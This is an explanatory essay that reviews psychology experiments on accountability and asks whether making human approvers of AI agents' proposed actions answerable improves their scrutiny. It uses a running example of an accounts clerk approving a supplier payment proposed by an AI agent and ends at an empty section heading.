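# Does making human approvers of AI actions answerable improve their scrutiny?

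## What it means to make an approver answerable

Accountability, in psychology, is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgements or decisions to someone else. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1970s, often to find out whether people who expect to explain themselves think more carefully or simply choose whatever is easiest to defend. The question now applies to companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to propose actions and ask an employee, the approver, to accept or refuse each action before the system carries it out. An approver is answerable, or accountable, when they expect that someone may ask them to justify what they accepted or refused.

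Suppose an accounts department processes invoices with an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can plan a series of steps and operate other software. The agent reads an email in which a long-standing supplier gives new bank details. It matches the email to an open invoice for £48,000 and proposes replacing the account number in the supplier's record, then paying the invoice into the new account. An employee sees the proposal on a screen with the agent's reasons: the email came from the supplier's usual address, the invoice matches a purchase order, and the payment is due tomorrow. Nothing happens until the employee presses "approve" or "refuse". Refusing delays a legitimate payment if the supplier wrote the email, while approving sends £48,000 to a fraudster if one wrote it from the supplier's hacked mailbox. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the employee can only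 find out who wrote the email by checking elsewhere, such as by ringing the supplier on a number the company already had on file.

Approval steps like this one are a standard recommendation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts confirmation prompts before high-impact actions among the controls that agents need if their actions are irreversible. A survey of agent designs, *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), lists what the person at the prompt must have: the relevant evidence, the proposed action, any unresolved uncertainty, and the authority to pause or reject. The employee in the accounts department has most of this, but the agent's reasons omit the one uncertainty that matters, whether the supplier still controls its mailbox. The survey also warns that review can become so burdensome that it is only nominal. Approving an action without inspecting it is usually called rubber-stamping.

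### What accountability consists of

In the psychological definition, accountability depends on what the approver believes. According to *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research on accountability at work, a person feels accountable when they expect that an audience they care about may evaluate a decision, that they may have to explain it, and that rewards or sanctions will follow, even if the evaluation never takes place. An employee whose company handbook makes approvers accountable for payments is not accountable in this sense if they have never read it and nobody has ever asked about an approval. An employee who wrongly believes that the auditors read every approval is accountable. The review also notes that many researchers separate accountability from responsibility, because accountability requires an outside audience, while a person can feel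 responsible with nobody watching.

Writing on AI governance often uses "accountability" in a different sense. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) uses it to mean that an organisation can reconstruct what happened and assign responsibility, so the framework calls for records of human approvals and overrides. Such a record lets the organisation trace an approval to the employee, but the employee may still not expect to be asked about the supplier's bank details.

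In a third sense, being answerable means being legally accountable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a loan-servicing agent whose human reviewer handled three hundred proposals a day and approved freezing customers' accounts. The book argues that the reviewer's approval does not transfer legal accountability under data protection law, which stays with the organisation. It presents this as a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal and its reviewer. The book calls a reviewer in this position a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame for a system's failure without having had the authority or information to prevent it. Legal accountability doesn't settle whether reviewers feel answerable, because an employee can expect to answer to a manager for a payment regardless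 of who is liable in court.

Even in the psychological sense, accountability is a bundle. It has four usual ingredients, and the accounts department could introduce them separately:

- Observation: a supervisor can see the employee's screen.
- Identifiability: the payment log stores the employee's name beside the approval.
- Expected evaluation: the employee knows that an auditor will rate a sample of approvals.
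- Reason-giving: the employee will have to explain why they approved.

Most experiments vary several elements of accountability at once. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political controversies. The unaccountable participants used code numbers instead of their names and learned that researchers at another institution would analyse their answers. The accountable participants signed their names and expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Any difference between the two groups could come from the signature, the tape, the listener or the need to give reasons.

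In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) tried to separate the elements of accountability. Their students wrote a short essay, on a question such as whether the United States should explore Saturn, and then graded it themselves on an eleven-point scale. The experiment that isolated identifiability divided 150 students into three groups. The first group expected to defend their grades to a named graduate student who would know who they were, and their grades averaged 7.21. The second had to justify their grades in writing but anonymously, and averaged 7.94. The third were anonymous and owed no justification, and averaged 8.27. The gap between the second and third groups was small enough to be chance, so justifying a grade anonymously had no detectable effect, while having to justify it under one's own name lowered the grades.

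These results don't rule out an effect of having to give reasons. When the experimenters checked, only 28 of 49 students in the anonymous group said that they would have to explain their grades, against 40 of 45 in the identifiable group, so the treatment may have been weaker for the anonymous students. A further experiment varied whether students expected a harsh judge or one who would form no impression, and Sedikides and colleagues concluded that identifiability works because people expect evaluation and start to dwell on their weaknesses. The experiments all measured how generous the grades were. A lower grade may be more accurate or only safer to defend, and the same is true of an approver's refusal.

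### Before or after, to whom, and for what

Research on accountability grew out of studies of negotiation in the early 1970s and expanded in the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others began to study how accountability changes thinking. Later work builds on Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. The literature was still small then. Hall and colleagues report that a 1998 search of management and psychology journals found fewer than 50 references, about half of them from five researchers and their colleagues. It has since grown considerably, and *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) covers 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. The titles of the included studies repeatedly mention auditors, negotiators and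 managers. The studies are unlikely to include people approving the actions of AI agents, because the search stopped in 2016.

Some assessments of this research are more encouraging than others. Aleksovska and colleagues report many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour, but caution that findings do not always carry over to public administration. Tetlock was less encouraging, telling Julie Beck for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement and only quite specialised ones make people more self-critical. Later studies also do not always confirm individual findings. A 2009 study reported that accountability weakens loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, but Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt found no such effect in two experiments reported in *Does holding decision-makers accountable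 make them less loss averse?* (2023).

Part of the disagreement comes from treating accountability as one thing. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers break it down by asking who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. For the employee in the accounts department, the answers differ mainly in when the employee must answer, to whom, and by what standard.

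Timing refers to when the employee learns that they must answer for the decision. Under pre-decisional accountability, they know before they see the evidence and take a position, so they can still ring the supplier. Under post-decisional accountability, they learn from the auditor's message after they have pressed "approve" and the money has gone, so they can only work on their explanation.

An audience is known if the employee knows its views, not just its identity. Suppose the employee answers to a department head who has complained all month about late payments. She is a known audience, because the employee knows she would like them to approve the payment. A security officer who wants every change of bank details blocked is also a known audience, with the opposite preference. An auditor whose leanings the employee cannot guess is an unknown audience, even if the two have met. Tetlock's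 model of how people cope with accountability predicts different behaviour in each case, since an employee can only adopt an audience's view if they know what it is.

The standard is what the audience judges. Under process accountability, the employee answers for how they decided, including whether they rang the supplier and on which number. Under outcome accountability, they answer for the result, which here is whether the supplier received its money. An employee who approves the change without reading it, when the email happens to be genuine, meets the outcome standard but fails the process standard. An organisation can also combine the two standards, and Tetlock and Mellers discuss several mixtures.

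### Two kinds of error

An approver can make a wrong approval, which accepts a harmful action such as the payment to the fraudster, or a wrong refusal, which rejects or delays a sound action such as the payment to the real supplier. Any change in how a company treats its approvers can affect how often both errors happen. The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a very poor measure of either.

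Suppose that 98 of every 100 proposals are sound and the other two are harmful. A perfect approver accepts 98, while an employee who never reads anything accepts all 100 and stops neither harmful proposal. A 98 per cent approval rate doesn't show whether an employee is reviewing carefully, because one who refuses two proposals in every hundred at random reaches the same rate and will almost always let both harmful ones through. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about weather forecasts, noting that anyone who predicts no rain every day of a summer in Phoenix, Arizona, will nearly always be right. Readers cannot judge scrutiny from a published approval rate for an AI agent unless they also know how many of the proposals deserved approval.

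An increase in refusals is just as hard to interpret. Tetlock and Mellers borrow an argument from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise. They imagine three analysts who judge whether countries are developing nuclear weapons. All three read the evidence equally well, but each requires a different amount of it before raising the alarm. The analyst with the lowest threshold misses the fewest weapons programmes but accuses the most innocent countries. They argue that accountability can only exchange one kind of error for the other unless it changes how well the analysts read the evidence.

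The same reasoning applies to payments. Suppose each proposal makes the employee suspicious to some degree, and they refuse it if their suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion of sound proposals follows a bell curve. Suspicion of harmful proposals follows a bell curve of the same width but with a higher centre, and the distance between the two centres measures the employee's skill. In the table, an ordinary inspector's curves are centred two standard deviations apart, and the inspector sets the threshold at the centre of the harmful curve. The figures are invented and show average results for 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are harmful.

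| Approver | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 980 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves everything unread | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses 20 at random | 980 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Ordinary inspector | 968 | 10 | 22 |
| Same skill, line one standard deviation lower | 828 | 3 | 155 |
| Same line, skill raised to three standard deviations | 961 | 3 | 22 |

The last two rows contain the same number of wrong approvals. In one, the employee has become more suspicious of everything, and prevents seven harmful payments but refuses 133 more legitimate ones. In the other, the employee has become better at telling harmful payments from legitimate ones, perhaps because they now ring suppliers, and prevents the same seven without refusing any more legitimate ones. A manager who looked only at approval rates would see a fall from 97 to 83 per cent in the first case, where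 scrutiny has not improved, and almost no change in the second.

The question for approvers of AI actions is therefore whether answerability would reduce wrong approvals without a larger rise in wrong refusals. To answer it, an experimenter who knows which proposals are harmful would have to give the same mix of proposals to people who expect to justify their decisions and people who don't. The two kinds of error also have to be weighted by the harm they do. A payment to a fraudster may lose the company the full £48,000, while a wrongly refused payment may lead to an apology and a late fee. With the invented figures above, 133 extra refusals would be worth accepting if a wrong approval did more than 19 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Tetlock and Mellers accept that an organisation can gain from moving its analysts' thresholds to where it wants them, but they treat this as different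 from improving judgement. A company that only wanted more refusals could tell its staff to refuse more often.

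## Why an unknown audience makes people think harder

Someone who expects to justify a decision can prepare by examining the decision or by guessing what the listener wants to hear. Tetlock's social contingency model is a theory of when people do each. He set out its basis in a 1985 chapter that pictured the decision-maker as a politician. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Accountability*, the chapter assumes that people everywhere have to account for their conduct and that they generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. Tetlock and colleagues add that people tend to be "cognitive misers", who decide in whichever way takes the least effort.

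### The model as a decision path

The model predicts what an accountable person will do from the answers to two questions:

1. Has the person already committed to a position? If so, the model predicts defensive bolstering. They collect reasons why they were right and their critics are wrong, because people don't want to look as if they lack the courage of their convictions.
2. If they have not committed, do they know the audience's views? If they do, the model predicts the acceptability heuristic: they adopt the position the audience is most likely to accept and save themselves the work of weighing the case. If they don't, it predicts preemptive self-criticism: they look for the objections a critic might raise before they settle on a position.

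When an employee in the accounts department answers to the department head, who has complained about late payments, they can simply approve the new bank details. If they answer instead to an auditor whose leanings they don't know, the auditor might object to a reckless payment or to a needless delay, so they have to consider both. They may then realise that a fraudster with access to the supplier's mailbox could have sent the same email. According to the model, if they have already pressed "approve", they will instead spend their effort justifying the approval by listing the matching invoice and the familiar address.

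Tetlock wanted the model to reconcile findings that seemed to conflict. Negotiators who expect to justify a deal to the people they represent find it harder to compromise, probably because they want to look tough. In some other experiments, accountable people thought more flexibly and made fewer errors, while in others they held more firmly to their positions. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board.

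People can also combine these strategies. They may guess at an unknown audience's views and move towards them while still thinking critically. When the audience is known, they may think through its point of view and come to share it. This second possibility turned out to matter when Tetlock and colleagues tested the model.

### The 1989 experiment

In 1983, Tetlock compared audiences whose views were known with audiences whose views were unknown. According to Psych Safety, participants who answered to someone with known liberal or conservative views moved their stated positions towards that person's, but their thinking became no more complex. Those who did not know the person's views kept their positions and thought in more complex ways. The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues repeated this comparison and also tested the effect of commitment.

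The researchers divided their 325 participants into four groups. The first group answered to nobody, the second to a discussion partner they knew nothing about, the third to a partner with consistently liberal views, and the fourth to a partner with consistently conservative views. The four political controversies were affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. Within each group, some participants wrote down their thoughts, with five minutes for each issue, before rating the policies on seven-point scales such as foolish to wise. The others rated the policies first.

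All the accountable participants knew about the coming conversation before they did either task. They also knew that their partner would see their ratings but that their written thoughts would stay confidential, so they had little reason to write thoughts just to impress the partner.

Coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, a scale from 1 to 7 for how many sides of a question a writer recognises and how far the writer connects them. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the scale with answers on capital punishment. One participant called the practice barbaric, could not see why some people found this hard to understand, and scored 1. Another thought some crimes deserve execution but worried about killing an innocent person, and scored 3 for recognising two sides without relating them. A third traced the disagreement to the different viewpoints of victims and criminals,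 supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain, and scored 5. Nobody scored 7. The scale measures the structure of an argument, so people can score high or low whichever side they take.

The table gives the average results. A higher attitude score means a more liberal position, and 4 is the midpoint.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, ratings first |
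|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Participants who wrote first and answered to a partner with unknown views had the most complex thoughts of any group, with an average complexity score of 2.05, against 1.56 for those who answered to nobody. The pattern was statistically significant on three of the four issues and went in the same direction on the fourth, tuition fees. The published test statistics imply a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The gain was modest in absolute terms, because a score of 2 marks only a transition towards openly recognising two sides, and the group's average was still below the score of the person who worried about executing the innocent.

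These participants could have protected themselves with less effort by choosing answers near the middle of the attitude scales. Tetlock and colleagues had considered this possibility beforehand, but the average attitude barely changed, from 4.80 to 4.68.

Among participants who rated the policies first, accountability had the opposite effect. Those who answered to a partner with unknown views scored 1.39 for complexity, compared with 1.64 for those who answered to nobody. Unaccountable participants scored about the same in either order, so commitment alone did not simplify their thinking. People bolstered their positions when they had both taken a stand and expected to defend it.

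The accountable participants who rated the policies first already knew about the conversation, so their accountability was pre-decisional. They still bolstered once they had committed themselves. Warning an employee that an auditor will ask questions may therefore achieve little if the employee presses "approve" within seconds and thinks afterwards. However, the experiment doesn't show how carefully these participants thought before rating the policies, because Tetlock and colleagues only collected their thoughts later.

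When participants knew their audience's views, those who wrote first shifted towards their partner as the model predicted, to about 5.5 for a liberal and 4.4 for a conservative. Unexpectedly, those who rated first did not shift significantly, even though the researchers had told them where the partner stood on all four issues. If conforming were automatic, they should have shifted just as far.

When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had written, the shifts shrank but did not disappear. They concluded that participants had changed their positions largely by trying to understand the partner's politics and taking some of it into their own view. This cast doubt on their term "heuristic", which implies a shortcut, because conforming took some thought, at least in this experiment.

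Most people in the study leaned liberal, and they listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Preparing for a conservative partner made their lists less one-sided. On a measure of how consistently a person's thoughts pointed the same way, where 1 means complete agreement, those who wrote first scored 0.74 with a conservative partner and 0.75 with an unknown one, against 0.82 with a liberal partner or none. Their complexity was still lower with a conservative partner than with an unknown one, so they listed more opposing points but connected them less than people with an unknown partner did. An employee inclined to approve might similarly notice more risks when preparing to face the security officer who wants every change of bank details blocked, even though they know the officer's views.

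Personality explained less than the researchers had expected. Dogmatic people wrote somewhat simpler thoughts overall but did not bolster more than others. Socially anxious people were more self-critical when the audience was unknown, and they bolstered more when they had already taken a stand and expected to meet a conservative.

### Experiments on common errors

Complexity scores don't measure whether accountable people reach better answers, and political opinions can't be marked right or wrong. In three other experiments, Tetlock used tasks in which psychologists had already documented a common error, and tested whether accountable people made that error less often.

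Tetlock's 1983 experiment used the evidence in a murder trial to test the primacy effect, the tendency to let early evidence dominate how one interprets later evidence. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that accountability eliminated the effect and improved participants' recall of the evidence. Psych Safety notes that participants benefited only if they knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence. For the employee in the accounts department, the early evidence might be the agent's first reason, that the email came from the supplier's usual address. An employee who learns of the audit after reading that reason may already have formed an impression that accountability no longer corrects.

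In 1985 Tetlock studied overattribution, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character or beliefs and neglect the pressures on them. In the standard test, participants learn that someone was assigned one side of a controversy to defend in an essay, and then estimate what the writer really thinks. They tend to assume that the writer believes the essay anyway. Tetlock found that accountability reduced this error by making people more sensitive to the writer's situation.

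A later test by another laboratory found a narrower benefit. In *Judgeability Concerns*, Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999) told 80 Belgian students about a person who had been instructed by a researcher to write an essay against either euthanasia or the closing of coal mines. In their first study, the students never saw the essay. They estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 1 (totally against) to 13 (totally in favour), and could circle the midpoint, 7, if they felt unable to judge. Students who expected to justify their answers to a research director in a recorded interview averaged 5.6. Anonymous students averaged 4.55, which is further from the midpoint, and so assumed more about the writer.

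When the researchers supplied the essay in later studies, accountability no longer removed the error unless the instructions also directed students towards an explanation that did not fit the topic, such as income for an essay on euthanasia. Corneille and colleagues argue that people express a judgement when they feel entitled to make one, and that accountability makes them question whether they are. A full essay can restore that feeling even when it reveals little about what the writer believes. An agent's detailed explanation of a payment might give an approver the same feeling.

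The third experiment was about confidence. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants real people's answers to 16 items from a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to other items. Accountable participants were less overconfident and more accurate. Tetlock and Boettger report that more complex thinking accounted for both improvements. Tetlock and colleagues add that making a task more important tends to worsen overconfidence, so accountability probably did more than persuade participants to take the task seriously.

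The gain in accuracy matters most for approvers, but it did not reappear in an experiment modelled on Tetlock's. Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, gave 112 undergraduates a hundred cases each, using data on men from a study at a Veterans Administration hospital in Boston. For each man, the students saw between two and eight personality scores and predicted his score for antisocial behaviour, from 0 to 19. They also gave a range that they were 75 per cent sure contained the right answer. Half expected to justify their strategy to other participants in a taped discussion, and the rest answered confidentially.

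Accountability had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the students' predictions. It made their confidence more realistic under some conditions, depending on which scores they saw. This is a demanding test because Ruscio could compare each prediction with a real result, and because the students made many judgements in a row, as approvers do. The students also had less to discover by thinking harder, because Ruscio had told them which scores were good predictors and which were poor.

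Ruscio had not expected accountability to improve accuracy. He reads the earlier research as showing that accountability makes people consider more of the available information, which he calls the scope of a judgement, but doesn't make them better at relying only on the useful part, which he calls its focus. This helps people who have overlooked something important, but it can harm the judgement of people who already have the one fact that matters and then read several that don't.

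### When harder thinking misleads

Tetlock and Boettger had designed an experiment with this risk in mind. They studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details make people rely less on a relevant fact. Their 160 undergraduates predicted a student's grades or judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. Before seeing any evidence, half were told to expect a taped interview about how people use information to form impressions of others, while the rest were anonymous.

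Some participants learned only that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned that he was cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, or that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. The researchers had tested these details beforehand and kept only those that at least 80 per cent of raters considered useless for predicting grades. They told participants that the average grade was about 3.0 and to predict that if they had no useful information.

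When participants saw only the hours of study, those who expected to explain themselves (the accountable participants) predicted grades that averaged 0.62 points from 3.0, in the direction the hours suggested. Unaccountable participants' predictions were almost the same, at 0.58 points. Adding irrelevant details reduced the distance to 0.11 points for accountable participants and 0.32 for unaccountable ones. The accountable participants had almost stopped using the hours of study, the only helpful fact they had. Judgements of David followed the same pattern. On an eleven-point scale, irrelevant details moved accountable participants' judgements from 2.55 points away from the midpoint to 0.45, and unaccountable participants' from 2.35 to 1.45.

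Accountable participants responded more strongly to everything on the page, whether or not it was useful. Simple caution cannot explain these results, because it would have moved predictions towards the average whatever the evidence. That did not happen when accountable participants knew only the hours of study. When further details supported the original clue, for example that the hard-working Robert also enjoyed intellectual activities, they made more extreme predictions than unaccountable participants (0.78 points from the average, compared with 0.67).

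Their written thoughts show how this happened. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades, and another took his cheerfulness for superficiality. A third thought his occasional sport meant he had plenty of energy and would do well. Among participants who saw irrelevant details, accountable ones scored 2.10 for integrative complexity and unaccountable ones scored 1.50. Without those details, the two groups scored about the same. Among everyone who read the irrelevant details, those with more complex thoughts also made less extreme predictions. Adjusting for complexity weakened the effect of accountability but did not remove it, so complex thinking is probably only part of the explanation.

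Tetlock and Boettger doubted whether the participants had made a mistake. People rarely mention irrelevant things in conversation, so a participant could sensibly assume that the researchers had included Robert's tennis for a reason. Expecting an interview about the evidence would strengthen that assumption. However, the researchers had told participants that they might not find the information useful. Robert was also a fictional student with no real grades, so nobody could check whose predictions were closer. Ruscio notes that people's predictions are often too extreme, in which case moderate dilution could make them more accurate.

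An approver reading the agent's screen is in a similar position. Suppose the agent reports that the supplier has traded with the company for eleven years and that its email was polite and free of spelling mistakes. An accountable employee may look for meaning in these facts because they appear beside the payment, but a fraudster with access to the supplier's mailbox could read eleven years of correspondence and copy its style. Extra details like these could therefore make an accountable employee worse at telling the fraudster from the supplier.

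### When accountability should help

Lerner and Tetlock drew the research together in 1999 by listing the conditions under which accountability is most likely to produce effortful, self-critical thought. The person must learn of it before forming an opinion, and the audience must meet five requirements:

- The person does not know its views.
- It cares about accuracy.
- It is interested in how the person decided more than in a particular outcome.
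- It is reasonably well informed.
- It has a legitimate reason to ask.

An auditor could meet all five requirements in the accounts department, but may not remain an unknown audience for long. After a few audits, employees will learn which approvals the auditor questions and which pass without comment. Psych Safety describes an arrangement that depends on keeping such preferences hidden. In Alexander George's "multiple advocacy", people from different parts of an organisation argue opposing cases while its leaders keep their views to themselves. Tetlock thought this approach particularly worthy of study.

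The experiments support some of these conditions better than others. Tetlock varied what participants knew about the audience's views and when they learned they were accountable, and both made a difference. In the 1989 experiment, the audience was only another participant, which suggests that the audience need not be especially well informed for people to think in more complex ways.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a better decision either. The accountable participants in the dilution experiment met most of them, since they learned of the interview before seeing any evidence, didn't know the interviewers' views, and were to be interviewed about how people use information. They thought in more complex ways but used the relevant fact less. Tetlock and Boettger observe that the earlier successes all came from tasks in which complex thinking was likely to reduce the error. Lerner and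 Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, therefore proposed a framework for predicting when accountability reduces a bias, has no effect, or makes matters worse.

Results from other researchers are similarly mixed. Tetlock and Mellers, who write that accountability "is no panacea", list studies in which it made people better at judging how two things vary together, or made their probability estimates more accurate. In other studies they list, it made people more susceptible to plausible but faulty reasoning, or indiscriminately averse to risk and ambiguity. One of the successes they count is *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983), which reports three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. It tested the hypothesis that time pressure makes people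 rely more on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, while fear about their own judgement makes them rely less on both. An approver with a long queue of proposals may feel the time pressure and the fear at once.

Most of these experiments used students, who usually risked no more than some awkwardness in a taped conversation. In the 1989 experiment, accountable participants said they were more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) but also that they had more fun. An employee who could lose their job over £48,000 is unlikely to enjoy an audit, and Fox and Staw's results suggest that insecurity makes people more defensive. There are other reasons why results from students may not apply to people at work. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, accountability had considerably different effects from those found in the laboratory.

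Complexity scores are also a poor substitute for a count of errors. Tetlock told Julie Beck in an interview carried by Government Executive (2017) that coders rate a president's rhetoric as more complex when it is full of qualifiers such as "however" and "although". If an employee approved the payment with a note that the email looks genuine, although mailboxes do get hacked, the note would score higher than "looks genuine" alone, even though the payment would go to the same account either way.

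Participants in Tetlock and Boettger's and Ruscio's experiments also could not look for more evidence. They could only weigh what the researchers gave them more carefully. The employee in the accounts department cannot find out who wrote the email by thinking harder about the agent's screen. Preemptive self-criticism would help only if imagining the auditor's objections led the employee to check by phone.

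## How people settle on the choice that is easiest to defend

An employee who expects the auditor's questions can prepare for them by picking the decision that will be hardest to criticise, without ringing the supplier. If they know what the auditor thinks, they can agree with it, which is the acceptability heuristic in Tetlock's model. If they don't know, they can look for an option backed by a reason that almost anyone would accept. Tetlock's model predicts that people facing an audience whose views they don't know will criticise their own thinking, but it doesn't predict which option they will then choose.

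### Agreeing with a known audience

People at work often know how the people they answer to like decisions to be made, even when they don't know what they think about a particular case. Brown tested the effect of this knowledge on staff from several advertising agencies in the 1999 experiment *Do the Right Thing*. Account managers, researchers and creative staff took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. They first judged 12 advertisements privately, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how useful the research was and whether participants expected to have to justify their predictions.

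Supervisors in account and research departments tend to favour numbers and analysis, while those in creative departments tend to favour empathy and personal judgement. Accountability widened this difference. Account and research staff who were held accountable gave the research more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, while accountable creative staff gave it less. Brown calls this "policy bolstering", favouring the way of deciding that one's own constituency prefers.

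Accountable participants paid close attention to the research, and they relied more on their own judgement when the research was of little use. But accountability also made them more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas in Tetlock and Kim's personality task it had made people less overconfident. Even without being told what to decide, an accounts employee might likewise rely on the agent's matching of invoices to purchase orders if their manager trusts it, or on a feeling about the email if their manager used to investigate fraud.

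Auditors' work is closer to an approver's, because they examine evidence that someone else has assembled and decide whether to accept it. Superiors increasingly review audits in progress, so junior auditors learn their superiors' views earlier than they used to. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, tested how this affects auditors' judgments of whether a client is a going concern (a business able to keep operating). Some of the auditors learned the view of the partner, the senior auditor in charge, before they evaluated the evidence. Kim's summary of the result, in *The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion*, is that auditors bias their processing of the evidence towards their supervisor's view without noticing.

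An auditor who knowingly tells the partner what the partner wants to hear still knows what the evidence suggested, unlike one whose reading of the evidence has shifted. Kim points out that getting auditors to put in more effort may correct deliberate distortion, but may not correct distortion they are unaware of. Similarly, an employee who knows that the department head wants the invoice paid may sincerely find the email more convincing. Approvers should therefore learn early that they will have to answer for a decision, but learn late, if at all, what the person they answer to thinks of it.

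Other experiments found that auditors lean towards a superior's view. In *Conscious and Subconscious Influences of a Superior's Known Preferences*, 125 senior auditors from large and small firms made judgements that favoured what their superior was known to prefer. The mix of deliberate and unconscious influence differed between large and small firms, as the researchers had predicted from the firms' systems of control. *The influence of partners' known preferences on auditors' sceptical judgements*, a study in China by Ying, Patel and Dela Cruz, found that a partner's preferences had more influence on auditors who felt more social pressure. Two employees who answer to the same department head might therefore conform to different degrees.

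People also interpret evidence to fit their own first impression, so hiding the superior's view would not remove all distortion. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, auditors and salespeople choosing between two alternatives interpreted new information in favour of whichever they already leaned towards, though auditors did so less. Holding them accountable in a way that resembled a supervisor's review reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople but not among auditors.

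### Choosing what anyone would accept

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied people who did not know their audience's tastes. He asked 372 students on marketing courses to choose between products. Some answered anonymously and in confidence. The others gave their names and learned that a booklet would list everyone's choices by surname, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify their own.

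One choice was between a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 six-pack with a rating of 75. Which is better depends on how much the buyer cares about quality. Some students also saw a third beer that was clearly worse than one of the first two but not the other. The table shows the share who chose the $2.80 beer.

| Beers on offer | Confidential choice | Expecting to justify it |
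|---|---|---|
| $1.90 (quality 65) and $2.80 (quality 75) | 64% | 73% |
| The same two, and one at $3.10 (quality 75) | 67% | 87% |
| The same two, and one at $2.20 (quality 65) | 57% | 53% |

The $3.10 beer costs more than the $2.80 one and is no better, so there is no reason to buy it. Adding an inferior option like this makes the option that beats it more popular, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Among students who answered in confidence, the share choosing the $2.80 beer varied by 10 percentage points depending on which inferior beer was present, compared with 34 points among those who expected to justify their choice. Across the two beers and two cars that Simonson tested, this variation was on average about 17 points greater for accountable students.

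Simonson proposes that accountable students wanted a reason their classmates would accept whether they cared more about price or quality. Either way, nobody could dispute that the $2.80 beer was a better buy than the $3.10 one. But that has no bearing on whether it was a better buy than the $1.90 beer, which was the difficult part of the choice.

Simonson thinks the accountable students also expected their classmates to approve of quality. More of them than of the anonymous students chose the $2.80 beer even when only two beers were on offer. When the cheaper beer was made to look good, 44 per cent of them chose it, only slightly more than the 42 per cent of anonymous students who did. He expects people who know their evaluator's preferences, as they might a spouse's, to follow those preferences instead of looking for an indisputable reason, but he did not test this.

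In a second effect, called the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it lies between two others. In one study, 26 per cent of students chose a calculator with 16 functions and a 3 per cent chance of needing repair when both alternatives had more functions and a higher chance of needing repair. The share was 48 per cent when one alternative had more functions and a higher chance of needing repair and the other had fewer functions and a lower chance.

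It is less clear whether accountability strengthens the compromise effect. It did in a pilot study of 147 students, but the main study found no reliable difference. Simonson suggests that the warning about justification was too weak at two of the three universities, and he did find the difference among students at his own. A result from one university, examined separately after the overall result failed, is weak evidence. But the warning was mild, since even the accountable students rated their expectation of having to justify their choices at only 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

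He also asked 100 other students to predict how the class would react to each choice. They expected an option that clearly beat another to be easier to justify and to attract less criticism. They expected a middle option to attract less criticism but not to be easier to justify, and some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy". A person may therefore choose an option because they can justify it well or because they expect it to attract little criticism.

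People thought carefully about these choices. When 21 graduate students thought aloud while choosing, 71 per cent of the recordings that ended in a middle option were longer than the median, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Students who chose the middle option were also more likely to discuss both its advantages and its disadvantages. Simonson concludes that people weigh the options, find no clear preference, and then use the defensible reason to break the tie. The more complex thinking that Tetlock had found in people with unknown audiences may therefore still end in a choice that depends on an irrelevant third option.

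Approvers usually have only two options, but an agent could offer them more. It might propose paying £24,000 now and the rest after a phone call, which sounds balanced but still sends £24,000 to the fraudster if the email is fake. Or it might list a transfer with a £25 fee beside a free one that arrives just as quickly. The free transfer is obviously better, so the employee could easily defend choosing it to an auditor, but both transfers would go to the same account. These examples go well beyond Simonson's evidence, since his students compared products described by two numbers and had nothing to lose by choosing badly.

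### Keeping things as they are

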